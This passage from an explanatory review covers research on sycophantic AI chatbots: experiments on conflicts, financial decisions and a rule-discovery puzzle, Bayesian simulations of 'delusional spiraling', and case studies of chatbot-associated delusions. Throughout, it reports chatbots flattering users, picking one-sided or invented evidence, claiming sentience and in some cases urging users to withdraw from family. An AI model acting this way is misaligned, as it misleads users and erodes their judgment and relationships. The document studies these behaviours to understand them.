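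The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined being someone Reddit users had blamed in one of four conflicts, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with an AI that took one of these two approaches. The sycophantic AI endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

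Participants rated how far they were in the right on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who got sycophantic replies rated themselves 2.04 and 1.53 points higher in the imagined conflicts and 1.04 points higher in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined conflicts and 0.49 points in the real ones. The effects may have been smaller for real conflicts because people know far more about their own quarrels than an AI does. In letters to the other person, 50 percent of those who got sycophantic advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others. The experiments did not measure whether participants later reconciled with the other person.

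One of these experiments also bears on whether a leader would trust an AI's praise more than a subordinate's. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs and told others that an AI had. People rated the supposedly human replies as better and more trustworthy, but the sycophantic replies influenced them about as much under either label. The supposed person was a stranger with no promotion to gain from flattery, so the experiment can't show whether a chief executive would discount her vice president's praise and accept the AI's.

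A powerful person might be swayed by agreeable AI advice if she thinks the AI is impartial. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective, and many participants described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest" even though it was only echoing them.

### Decisions with and without AI

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared people who consulted an AI with people who decided alone. They gave each of 1,510 Americans ten decisions from a set of 30, most with real money at stake. The decisions included dividing $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, forecasting a company's earnings, estimating a tax bill and choosing how much money to share with a stranger.

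After reading about a decision, participants said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide immediately or to first talk for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. The ordinary chatbot was designed to resemble ChatGPT. The more sycophantic one had the same instructions plus one telling it to help users feel confident about their leaning and their reasons for it.

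Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Sixty-two percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it agreed with and flattered users in all 30 kinds of decision. If people had taken this advice at face value, those leaning toward the stock fund would have put even more money into it, and those leaning toward savings would have put in even less.

They did the opposite. Without AI, the average choices of people leaning in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people who had leaned toward a higher number chose 0.113 standard deviations lower than they would have alone, and those who had leaned toward a lower number chose 0.103 higher:

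change in the gap = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

The AI therefore closed about a fifth of the gap. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 kinds of decision, though often by too little to be statistically significant on its own.

A first instinct may be right, so moving away from it isn't always an improvement. But on the seven decisions with correct answers, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. It also made them more certain of their choices, by 0.14 standard deviations on these seven and 0.12 on the rest. Conlon and Schwardmann treat the extra certainty on decisions without a correct answer as a sign of better decision-making. That is doubtful, since reassurance can make people more certain even when they have chosen badly.

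The more sycophantic chatbot is a better test of the concern about leaders. Of the considerations it raised, 77 percent supported the user's leaning. People who talked to it made choices about as far apart as those of people without AI (a change of −0.03, indistinguishable from zero). The additional sycophancy canceled the benefit of the advice but didn't make choices more one-sided than they would have been without AI.

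The more sycophantic chatbot did make people more confident that their initial leaning was right, by 0.12 standard deviations, while the ordinary one did not. It also seemed to improve accuracy less, although that difference could be due to chance. A chief executive who consulted an AI like this might offer the same $400 million for the software firm that she would have offered without it, but argue harder for the offer if a director objected.

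The two chatbots differed by a single instruction, and its effect depended on the model. With GPT-4o, the ordinary version narrowed the gap by 0.17 standard deviations and the more sycophantic version narrowed it by 0.12. With the newer GPT-5.2, the ordinary version narrowed it by 0.26, but the more sycophantic version didn't narrow it. A better model may give more useful advice but also follow a request for reassurance more closely, and leaders can write such requests into their own settings.

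Most experts did not predict these results. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 85 percent correctly predicted that the ordinary chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82 percent expected a sycophantic chatbot to push choices further apart. Only six predicted both that it would bring choices closer together and that sycophancy would work against this. The idea that agreeable AI distorts decisions is intuitive, but most experts wrongly accepted it for these tasks, so their agreement is a poor substitute for evidence about leaders.

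### Political opinions and self-regard

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their certainty, while chatbots that challenged them reduced both. People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

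The sycophantic chatbots also made people more inclined to think they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This tendency, called overplacement, resembles what Park and colleagues found in chief executives whose colleagues flattered them. In the chatbot study, though, the researchers decided who got the flattery, so existing vanity can't explain the result.

The political results depend on instructions that made the chatbots unusually agreeable or disagreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann report that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in the same experiments.

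Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. How often people changed their opinions didn't differ significantly between versions, but with only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

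However, people who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than people who talked to the standard version. On a separate test, the standard version already agreed with users' stated views 72 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the accuracy-first version. If people are used to an AI that mostly agrees with them, a more candid AI may change their confidence more than a more flattering one does.

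### Why do the results differ?

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team compared the agreeable AI with. In the live conversations run by Cheng and colleagues, people rated themselves at about 5.2 out of 7 after sycophantic advice and 4.2 after critical advice. If their rating without any advice would have been 5.0, sycophancy raised it by only 0.2 points and criticism lowered it by 0.8. If it would have been 4.2, sycophancy caused the whole difference. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because it had no neutral version. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

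A later experiment suggests that criticism may account for much of the effect. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Cheng, compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This makes the earlier result harder to attribute to agreement alone, but doesn't overturn it, because blame and perspective-taking aren't the same as feeling right or being willing to apologize.

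For the pump maker's chief executive, the right comparison depends on what the AI replaces. If she uses it instead of calling a finance chief who would have opposed the deal, it should be compared with a critical adviser. If she would otherwise have decided alone, it should be compared with having no AI, and an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot may well improve her decision.

What the advice is about also matters. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had learned about each decision a few minutes earlier and had no reputation to defend, whereas people recalling a quarrel have already taken a side. An acquisition can involve both situations. Estimating the software firm's revenue is much like the forecasting tasks, but admitting that announcing the deal was a mistake is more like apologizing after a quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy might do more harm in decisions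 tied to people's identity or ego. They found no significant difference between their moral decisions and the others, so moral content alone doesn't seem to explain the conflicting findings.

The experiments also measured different outcomes. Cheng, Rathje and their colleagues mainly asked people what they believed or intended, while Conlon and Schwardmann recorded what people chose. Effects on confidence and choices can differ even within one experiment. The more sycophantic chatbot would have looked more harmful in a survey that measured only people's confidence than in a study of their choices.

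The results are easier to reconcile if we look at which facts and arguments the AI mentioned. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts, rather than validation, made people's views more extreme and certain, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of arguments that supported the user's leaning predicted the effect on choices better than flattery did. Cheng and colleagues noticed that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) examines a similar problem in a task where people try to discover a hidden rule.

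An AI could therefore compliment the chief executive on her instincts and still improve her decision, as long as it mentioned the software firm's two big customers. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, more than a third of the ordinary chatbot's points didn't support the user's leaning. Some of those points were probably new to the user, and an AI that left them out would offer only reassurance.

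Research on human flattery is a reason not to rely too heavily on this explanation. The flattered chief executives in Park and colleagues' study apparently received as much bad news as the others and were still overconfident. Perhaps a year of compliments changes how people interpret unwelcome facts, an effect that a three-minute conversation is too short to reveal.

### Do people prefer the agreeable version?

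People may keep using a sycophantic AI because many of them prefer it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher and said they were 13 percent more likely to return to the AI that gave them. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of an AI, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, while people who chose the challenging version were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

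Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again. These differences are tiny, but they run against the idea that more flattery always pleases people more. Similarly, Naveed and Fain's participants rated the sycophantic versions of an AI no higher than the standard version, although they found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the standard one.

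These findings are consistent if people prefer ordinary agreeableness to criticism but don't want much more of it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) offers another part of the explanation. In the study, 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's behavior. The ratings separated into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement about the conversation. People who saw more excitement tended to view the chatbot favorably, while those who saw more obsequiousness tended to view it unfavorably. The results for uncritical agreement were mixed.

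An executive might therefore quickly tire of an AI that calls her a genius, but keep using one that is enthusiastic about her plans and rarely questions them. The second would be more dangerous because she would have less reason to notice that it was too agreeable.

### What happens over weeks of use?

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but a leader might consult the same AI for years. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the most relevant longer study. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to a group that had no AI conversations. Those with an AI were supposed to have 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. The researchers picked situations in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, so that uncritical support could do harm.

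By the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than that of people who used the neutral AI. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 points compared with 5.70), though both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

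The result about effort comes from a separate experiment with one conversation, although the paper's title says that sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful over time. In the experiment, 592 people discussed a problem with a sycophantic or neutral AI and then thought about raising it with someone they would normally confide in. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected that person to take slightly more effort to understand them. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. A random person from the sycophantic group would report this feeling more strongly than one from the neutral group about 57 percent of the time.

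This is the best experimental evidence so far that an AI could displace a leader's other advisers. But the effect is small, and participants were discussing personal problems. A company's rules can also force a leader to consult people she doesn't feel like talking to.

The three-week study found little sign that people became worse at correcting themselves. The researchers measured intellectual humility, roughly the willingness to accept that one might be wrong, before and after the study. Sycophantic and neutral AI had almost identical effects on it. Unlike participants in the shorter experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people who used the sycophantic AI didn't become significantly more likely to rate themselves as better than average. They showed a weak tendency to rate themselves above particular people in their lives, but this could easily be due to chance.

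People who used the sycophantic AI felt more certain of their views than those who used the challenging AI, but no more certain than those who used the neutral one. Without the neutral group, the study would have seemed to show that sycophancy raises certainty over several weeks.

Three weeks is still short compared with a term in office. The AI, a version of GPT-4o, also had no memory of earlier conversations, so the study didn't test personalization. A system with a record of the chief executive's grievances against two directors might affect her quite differently.

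A four-week randomized trial by Fang and colleagues offers even less support for a strong effect. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (Tamai and Dan, 2026) reports that the trial's assigned conditions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more likely to use it in problematic ways. Heavy use might have caused these problems, or lonely people might have sought out the chatbot. Isolated leaders might likewise turn to AI most, so comparing heavy and light users could make AI look more harmful than it is. These outcomes also don't measure how well people make decisions.

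### Would powerful people respond the same way?

The participants in these studies were ordinary users, mostly American adults recruited online. Some may have managed other people, but Cheng, Conlon, Ibrahim and their co-authors report no measure of participants' power or status. Cheng and colleagues found that the effects of sycophancy remained after accounting for demographics, personality and attitudes toward AI. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects weren't concentrated among people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI. These findings suggest that susceptibility is fairly widespread, so there is no obvious reason to think powerful people are immune. A forecasting experiment with executives involved participants more like the powerful people considered here, but it didn't vary how agreeable the AI was.

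Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did. That is mildly reassuring about leaders who consult AI every day. But the researchers didn't assign how often people used AI, and frequent users may be better at getting useful information out of a chatbot.

Leaders may benefit less than these participants did. The ordinary chatbot helped despite its sycophancy, probably because people took its opposing points seriously. In experiments on power, See and colleagues found that people who had recalled having power moved less toward advice that differed from their own estimates. If leaders similarly discount an AI's objections but accept its support, a conversation that moderates most people's choices could leave a leader's plan unchanged and make her more confident in it.

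## Can agreeable replies mislead even a careful reasoner?

An agreeable AI might mislead even a leader who isn't vain and who weighs evidence carefully, if she is wrong about how the AI chooses what to tell her. The argument relies on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how much new evidence should change a belief.

### Ten encouraging replies

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A 10 percent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9. To take new evidence into account, you multiply the odds by a measure of its strength:

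new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose an honest adviser approves 60 percent of realistic forecasts and 40 percent of unrealistic ones. His approval multiplies the odds that a forecast is realistic by 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. Another adviser approves 90 percent of both kinds. His approval multiplies the odds by 1, so it shouldn't change anyone's confidence in the forecast.

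In an invented example, the pump maker's chief executive thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the software firm will double its revenue within two years. She discusses the idea with an AI on ten evenings and gets an encouraging reply each time. If she treats every reply as fresh evidence worth a factor of 1.5, her odds become:

(1 ÷ 9) × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 6.4

That is a probability of about 86 percent. Her arithmetic is correct, but if the AI would have encouraged her whatever the firm's prospects, her estimate should still be 10 percent. If the first reply did deserve its factor of 1.5 but the other nine only repeated it, her estimate should be about 14 percent.

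If she is more suspicious and multiplies her odds by only 1.1 each time, she ends at about 22 percent. The difference between 1.1 and 1.5 is hard to notice in a single conversation, but over ten conversations, multiplying by 1.5 would take her to over 85 percent.

Suppose she has reached 86 percent and her finance chief, who has studied the firm's contracts independently, objects. If his objection divides her odds by five, her belief falls to about 56 percent, which cancels the effect of roughly four encouraging replies. A second, equally strong independent objection would lower it to about 20 percent. Losing two good critics could therefore do as much damage as eight evenings of encouragement.

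She also has to give the finance chief's objection its proper weight, and the experiments on power suggest she may not. If she only halves her odds in response, she is still about 76 percent confident.

His silence can mislead her too. Suppose she expects him to object to 80 percent of unrealistic forecasts and 20 percent of realistic ones. If he says nothing, she should multiply her odds that the forecast is realistic by four (80 ÷ 20), which would raise her estimate from 10 percent to about 31 percent. But if he has stopped objecting to anything, his silence contains no information, and her estimate should have stayed at 10 percent.

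### A hidden rule

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Batista and Griffiths, models what happens when a chatbot picks examples to fit its user's theory. The user begins with several possible theories, picks one at random, weighted by how likely she finds each, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores her theory and gives examples of how the world works, so she gradually approaches the truth. A sycophantic chatbot gives the examples she would expect to see if her theory were right. If she mistakes these for ordinary evidence, she becomes more and more certain of her theory.

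Suppose 100 users each give the true explanation a 30 percent chance. After enough sycophantic examples, about 30 will be nearly certain of the truth and about 70 will be nearly certain of something false. Average belief in the truth is still 30 percent, so the group has learned nothing even though its members have become more confident.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. People see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Many guess that the numbers go up by two and test sequences such as 8-10-12, which fit that guess but also fit much broader rules. In the new version, the rule was just that all three numbers are even. The 557 participants saw 2-4-6 and then two more sequences from a chatbot that used GPT-5.1. After each sequence, they stated their best guess and rated how likely it was to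 be correct, from 0 to 100. Different groups used chatbots with different instructions:

| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Contradicted the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Confirmed the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Ran the game with no instructions about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

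The default chatbot, in the last row, had much the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot suppressed discovery and inflated confidence. The confirming chatbot also had instructions to follow the true rule, so it could mislead people without showing them any false examples.

People trying to work out a hidden rule for number sequences found it about twice as often when they saw random examples of the rule as when they saw examples chosen to contradict their guess. A sequence such as 2-8-14 refutes "goes up by two" but still wrongly suggests that the numbers must increase. Random even numbers can rule out several mistakes at once. A finance chief who attacks every plan may therefore be less useful than a random sample of the company's figures.

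Another chatbot praised people enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to show. Of the people who used it, 11.8 percent found the rule, no worse than with the default chatbot. This fits the idea that the choice of evidence matters more than compliments.

The results for confidence are stronger than those for discovery. The default chatbot's disadvantage in discovery against the contradicting one was barely significant, even in a test for a difference in that direction only (p = 0.043). The difference between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could be due to chance. The researchers also found the default and confirming chatbots statistically equivalent, but their definition of equivalence allowed discovery rates to differ by up to 11.9 percentage points, about twice the default chatbot's rate.

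No group worked without a chatbot, so "suppressed" means that people did worse than they would have with random evidence. They might have done just as badly alone. The puzzle also took only about five minutes and had little at stake, unlike a decision about a $400 million acquisition.

### When every fact is true

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations about a single claim, such as whether vaccines are safe. The user starts out 50 percent sure that the claim is true. In each round she voices an opinion at random, with odds that match her belief, so if she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are safe, she has a 70 percent chance of saying they are. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing toward the truth. When it replies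 impartially, it passes on one of them at random. When it replies sycophantically, it presents whatever evidence best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to make that evidence up.

She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming the chatbot is impartial. Each reply multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, as in the invented example. Her new belief makes her more likely to voice the same opinion again, which the chatbot then responds to. Real conversations seem to involve a similar loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyzed the chat logs of people with delusional beliefs and reports that a model with influence in both directions fitted them better than one without the chatbot's influence on the user.

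Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic spiral as the user becoming more than 99 percent sure of the false claim at any point in 100 rounds. Reaching that level takes 12 more replies supporting the claim than opposing it. A spiral in this sense is extreme overconfidence, which is much broader than clinical delusion. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) criticizes accounts like this for treating the harm mainly in terms of particular beliefs. The criticism applies to hubris too, because a leader's contempt for colleagues is more than a mistaken belief about one claim.

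The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the conversations produced a catastrophic spiral. Such a chatbot's replies contain no information about the truth, so what the user ends up believing depends largely on the opinions she happens to voice early on. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were more common than with an impartial chatbot. That increase was statistically significant, but with 10,000 conversations even a very small increase can be.

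Half of the simulated users avoided the spiral even with the most sycophantic chatbot, and users who started out more confident of the truth were less likely to spiral. Popular accounts have exaggerated the risk. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes the spiral as "structurally guaranteed", however skeptical the user is at first.

Chandra and colleagues then simulated a chatbot that could report only true evidence but could still choose which piece to report. This reduced the number of spirals without eliminating the effect of sycophancy. The model's own numbers show why. When the user voices the false opinion, an impartial reply supports it 40 percent of the time. A selective chatbot can support it whenever at least one of its two facts points the wrong way:

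1 − 0.6² = 0.64, or 64 percent of the time

With ten facts to choose from, the AI could support the false opinion more than 99 percent of the time. An AI with access to all of a company's files could probably find true support for almost any plan its chief executive liked. It could tell her that the software firm's revenue is growing, that most of its customers renewed last year and that its engineers rarely leave. All of this could be true, and she still wouldn't know that one of the firm's two big customers is about to leave.

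The user's starting belief also matters. If the chatbot always selects from two true facts, a user who gives the false claim less than about a 71 percent chance will tend to drift back toward the truth, while a more confident user will tend to drift further from it. So the same chatbot could correct an analyst with a vague hunch and entrench a chief executive who has already made up her mind.

### Does it help to know that the AI is agreeable?

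All of these simulated users assumed the chatbot was impartial. Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew it might be sycophantic but didn't know how often. These users updated their beliefs about the claim and the chatbot at the same time.

Informing users helped a great deal. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that the chart of catastrophic spirals runs only to 1.5 percent for informed users, compared with 60 percent for unsuspecting users. Informed users were still at greater risk than with an impartial chatbot when 10 to 50 percent of replies were sycophantic. Above about 60 percent, the risk fell because constant agreement was easy to detect. An informed leader might therefore be safer with an AI that always flatters her than with one that does so occasionally.

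A chatbot that selected true facts misled informed users more often than one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selection is harder to detect. When informed users recognized heavy sycophancy, they mostly ignored the chatbot and stayed near 50 percent confidence. A warning can prevent false certainty, but a leader who heeds it still has to learn the truth from someone else.

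Real people seem to benefit less from warnings. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked with a sycophantic chatbot about a real personal conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those who saw the banner trusted the chatbot slightly less and rated it as less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But the banner didn't reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The results don't rule out a small benefit, since the banner could have reduced how right people felt by up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

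The difference may be partly because the simulated users knew much more than anyone could learn from a banner. They knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies and were unsure only how often it does so. A chief executive who knows that her AI "may agree" with her still has to guess whether to weight a particular reply by a factor of 1.5, 1.1 or 1.

### Results and counterarguments

The simulated users learned about the world only from the chatbot, but a chief executive also sees sales figures, cancelled orders and her company's share price. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) models what happens when outside evidence arrives. In its equations, an agreeable chatbot and a user who enjoys flattery can together produce two stable beliefs, one realistic and one false. If the user holds the false belief, weak contrary evidence shifts her slightly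 and temporarily, but strong evidence can move her to the realistic one. Escaping the false belief is harder if the chatbot selects every fact to suit her. The researchers didn't fit the equations to data from real people, so they can't say how strong the evidence would have to be.

Real-world results protect better against misleading encouragement when they come quickly and are easy to interpret. If the chief executive raises the price of a pump by 20 percent and orders collapse within a month, encouragement will not hide the failure. But the results of an acquisition may take years to appear, and she can blame disappointing ones on the economy or the managers she inherited.

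Some users may also resist correction. *Playing games with knowledge* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) extended Chandra and colleagues' simulation with a system that intervened whenever a user seemed to be spiraling. Among simulated users who wanted the truth, 0.8 percent became very sure of the false claim, compared with 38.7 percent of those who wanted validation. But the researchers programmed the second group to undo 60 percent of each correction, so much of the gap follows from that assumption. The system also changed users' beliefs directly, which no real AI can do.

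The other important assumption is that the AI leaves out counterarguments. If six of the ten replies in the invented example had supported the chief executive's idea and four had opposed it with equal strength, her belief would have risen only from 10 to 20 percent. Including counterarguments may help explain why the ordinary chatbot tested by Conlon and Schwardmann moderated people's choices despite its sycophancy. But chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence in conversations with users who developed delusional beliefs, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026).

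Evidence selected by one side can also offset evidence selected by the other. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes a model in which a jury wrongly treats the evidence it sees as a random sample. When both sides produce evidence, the jury still reaches the decision it would have made with all the information. The chief executive could likewise make a good decision despite using a one-sided AI if her finance chief argued the other side equally well.

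The chief executive can also check what an argument says, which the users in Chandra and colleagues' model couldn't do because they received only a signal for or against the claim. If an AI tells her about the software firm's two big customers, she can look at the accounts. But she can't check a fact that the AI leaves out unless she thinks to ask about it or somebody else brings it up.

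## What do reports of chatbot-reinforced delusion show?

Some people have lost touch with reality during long exchanges with a chatbot, and a few have given researchers the transcripts. These cases are more extreme than the overconfidence that most experiments measure, and unlike the simulations of spiraling belief, they involve real people. They could show how far an agreeable AI can move someone's beliefs, but only if the AI caused the change.

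Journalists often call these cases "AI psychosis", and the technology executive Aaron Levie has applied the phrase to other executives. The term isn't in any diagnostic manual. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous calls it a media label and says that what doctors see in emergency departments and clinics looks very different from the press reports. Psychosis also covers hallucinations and disorganized thought as well as delusions, but most of the reports are mainly about delusions.

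Joseph Pierre, a UCSF psychiatrist who has treated a handful of such patients, prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" (UCSF, 2026), which leaves open whether the AI caused the psychosis. "Chatbot-associated delusion" is a narrower term for any delusion that appeared or grew during heavy chatbot use, whatever the cause.

### Cause, amplifier or subject

Suppose the pump maker's chief executive came to believe that the software firm's founder was sending her secret messages through the firm's annual report. If she had been well, and would have stayed well without her AI, the AI helped cause the delusion. If she already suspected there were messages and the AI helped her decode them, it amplified the delusion. But if she thought the AI itself was sending the messages, it might just be the subject of a delusion that would have arisen anyway, as a radio might have been in 1950.

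Torous and two co-authors divide the possibilities slightly differently. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) summarizes their four roles for the AI: a catalyst of new symptoms, an amplifier of existing ones, a co-author of harmful stories, and an object of the delusion. One case can involve several of these, since a chatbot can help write a story in which it is the main character.

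People had delusions about new technology long before chatbots existed. A 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, in one case through invisible wires connected to the bed. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* argues from this history that AI is probably not producing a new illness, although it accepts that chatbots differ from books and films because they answer the user. *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* examined 29 court judgments about people whose delusions involved AI, and AI was central to the delusion in only 15 of the cases.

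### How common are these cases?

In the largest study of patients, described in Aarhus University's *New research*, a team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the electronic records of nearly 54,000 people who had used psychiatric services in one region of Denmark. The records ran from September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, to June 2025. Of more than 10 million clinical notes, 181 mentioned a chatbot, and these concerned 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and agreed that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. Delusions were the most common main problem, recorded for 11 of the 38.

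That is 0.07 percent of patients for any kind of harm and 0.02 percent for delusions, but the true rates could be much higher or lower. Staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, and many more than 126 patients must have used one. Østergaard thinks the study found only a small fraction of the cases. On the other hand, the notes can't show that a chatbot made anyone worse, and the researchers also counted patients for whom AI was only the subject of a delusion. Mentions of harm rose over time, and Østergaard thinks this was partly because staff became more aware of chatbots. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as learning about their symptoms or relieving loneliness.

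OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07 percent of all people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, as do 0.01 percent of messages. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate implies about 560,000 people a week. The 0.07 percent figure matches the Danish percentage only by coincidence, because the Danish figure covers several kinds of harm to psychiatric patients over almost three years.

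OpenAI warns that its detection system also flags people who are well. Because signs of psychosis or mania are so rare, even a small error rate matters. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 users show these signs, and that the system catches all of them but wrongly flags another 60. It would flag 70 in 100,000, or 0.07 percent, and six out of seven of those people would be well. The system could also miss people, particularly those whose delusions sound like ordinary ambition, such as "my company will replace the banking system".

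Even a perfect count of users with signs of psychosis would not show how many had them because of ChatGPT, since people who were already ill use it too. Population studies have found that roughly 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year. At that rate, 800 million users would have about 200,000 first episodes a year even if chatbots had no effect. Newspapers could therefore find hundreds of people who became psychotic while using ChatGPT without it having caused any of those cases.

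### What happens in the conversations?

Transcripts can show what the chatbot contributed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analyzed the largest collection so far, 391,562 messages from 19 people who volunteered because they felt a chatbot had harmed them. Many of them came from a support group. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the study can describe how such conversations go but not how often they happen.

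An AI model labeled the messages for 28 kinds of content. The researchers checked a sample of 560 labels by hand, and the model's labels matched those of the majority of human raters 78 percent of the time. This accuracy is high enough to identify broad patterns but too low to judge individual messages.

The 19 people exchanged an average of about 20,600 messages each, in about 250 conversations. Half of the conversations had no more than 14 messages, so a minority of very long ones made up much of the total. Nine people developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of traveling faster than light, and nine had long discussions about whether the AI was sentient. Four felt they had supernatural powers, and three felt that someone was watching them.

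The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent of their messages. One told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". The paper gives the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic in some way as more than 70 percent in one place and more than 80 percent in another. Both figures are probably too high, because they include summaries of what the user had just said, which good listeners often give too.

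The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem. Someone who spent months discussing an ordinary novel with the same chatbot might have received nearly as much praise. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, which was also among the more sycophantic models in SycoDrift. However, the researchers found sycophancy and delusions in GPT-5 chats too.

In the same study, when either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. When a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest was over 50 percent longer. These statements may have kept people talking, but people who were already absorbed in a conversation may also have been more likely to make or prompt them.

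*Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports on the study's first nine interviews with people from an online community for those who had been through such "spirals". Some had come to see themselves as saviors, and some had rejected their family members' concerns. One participant called the experience a "shortcut to being remembered, and to be seen, and to be discovered". Another refused to give up chatbots because they made work so much more productive, a reason many executives would recognize.

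The interviews don't independently confirm the transcripts, because Jared Moore worked on both studies and his team says it interviewed many of the people whose logs it analyzed. People in a community built around spirals have also had time to learn a shared way of describing them.

Similar patterns appear in press reports. *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, *The Lancet Psychiatry*, 2026) collected 20 cases from the media. A conference summary of the same project, *Delusions by design* (2026), describes three recurring themes: a spiritual or messianic revelation, a sentient or godlike AI, and a romance with the AI. People often began with practical tasks and gradually became fixated. According to Augustin and colleagues, chatbots in some reported cases allegedly advised users to see less of their family and friends. One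 man with no previous mental illness spent more than 300 hours talking to a chatbot.

In these cases, people typically seem to start by using the chatbot for practical tasks, then have longer and more personal conversations, develop an increasingly grand idea that the chatbot validates, and withdraw from people who doubt it. But journalists choose dramatic cases, and their articles influence who later contacts researchers. People whose strange ideas faded overnight are unlikely to appear in any of these studies.

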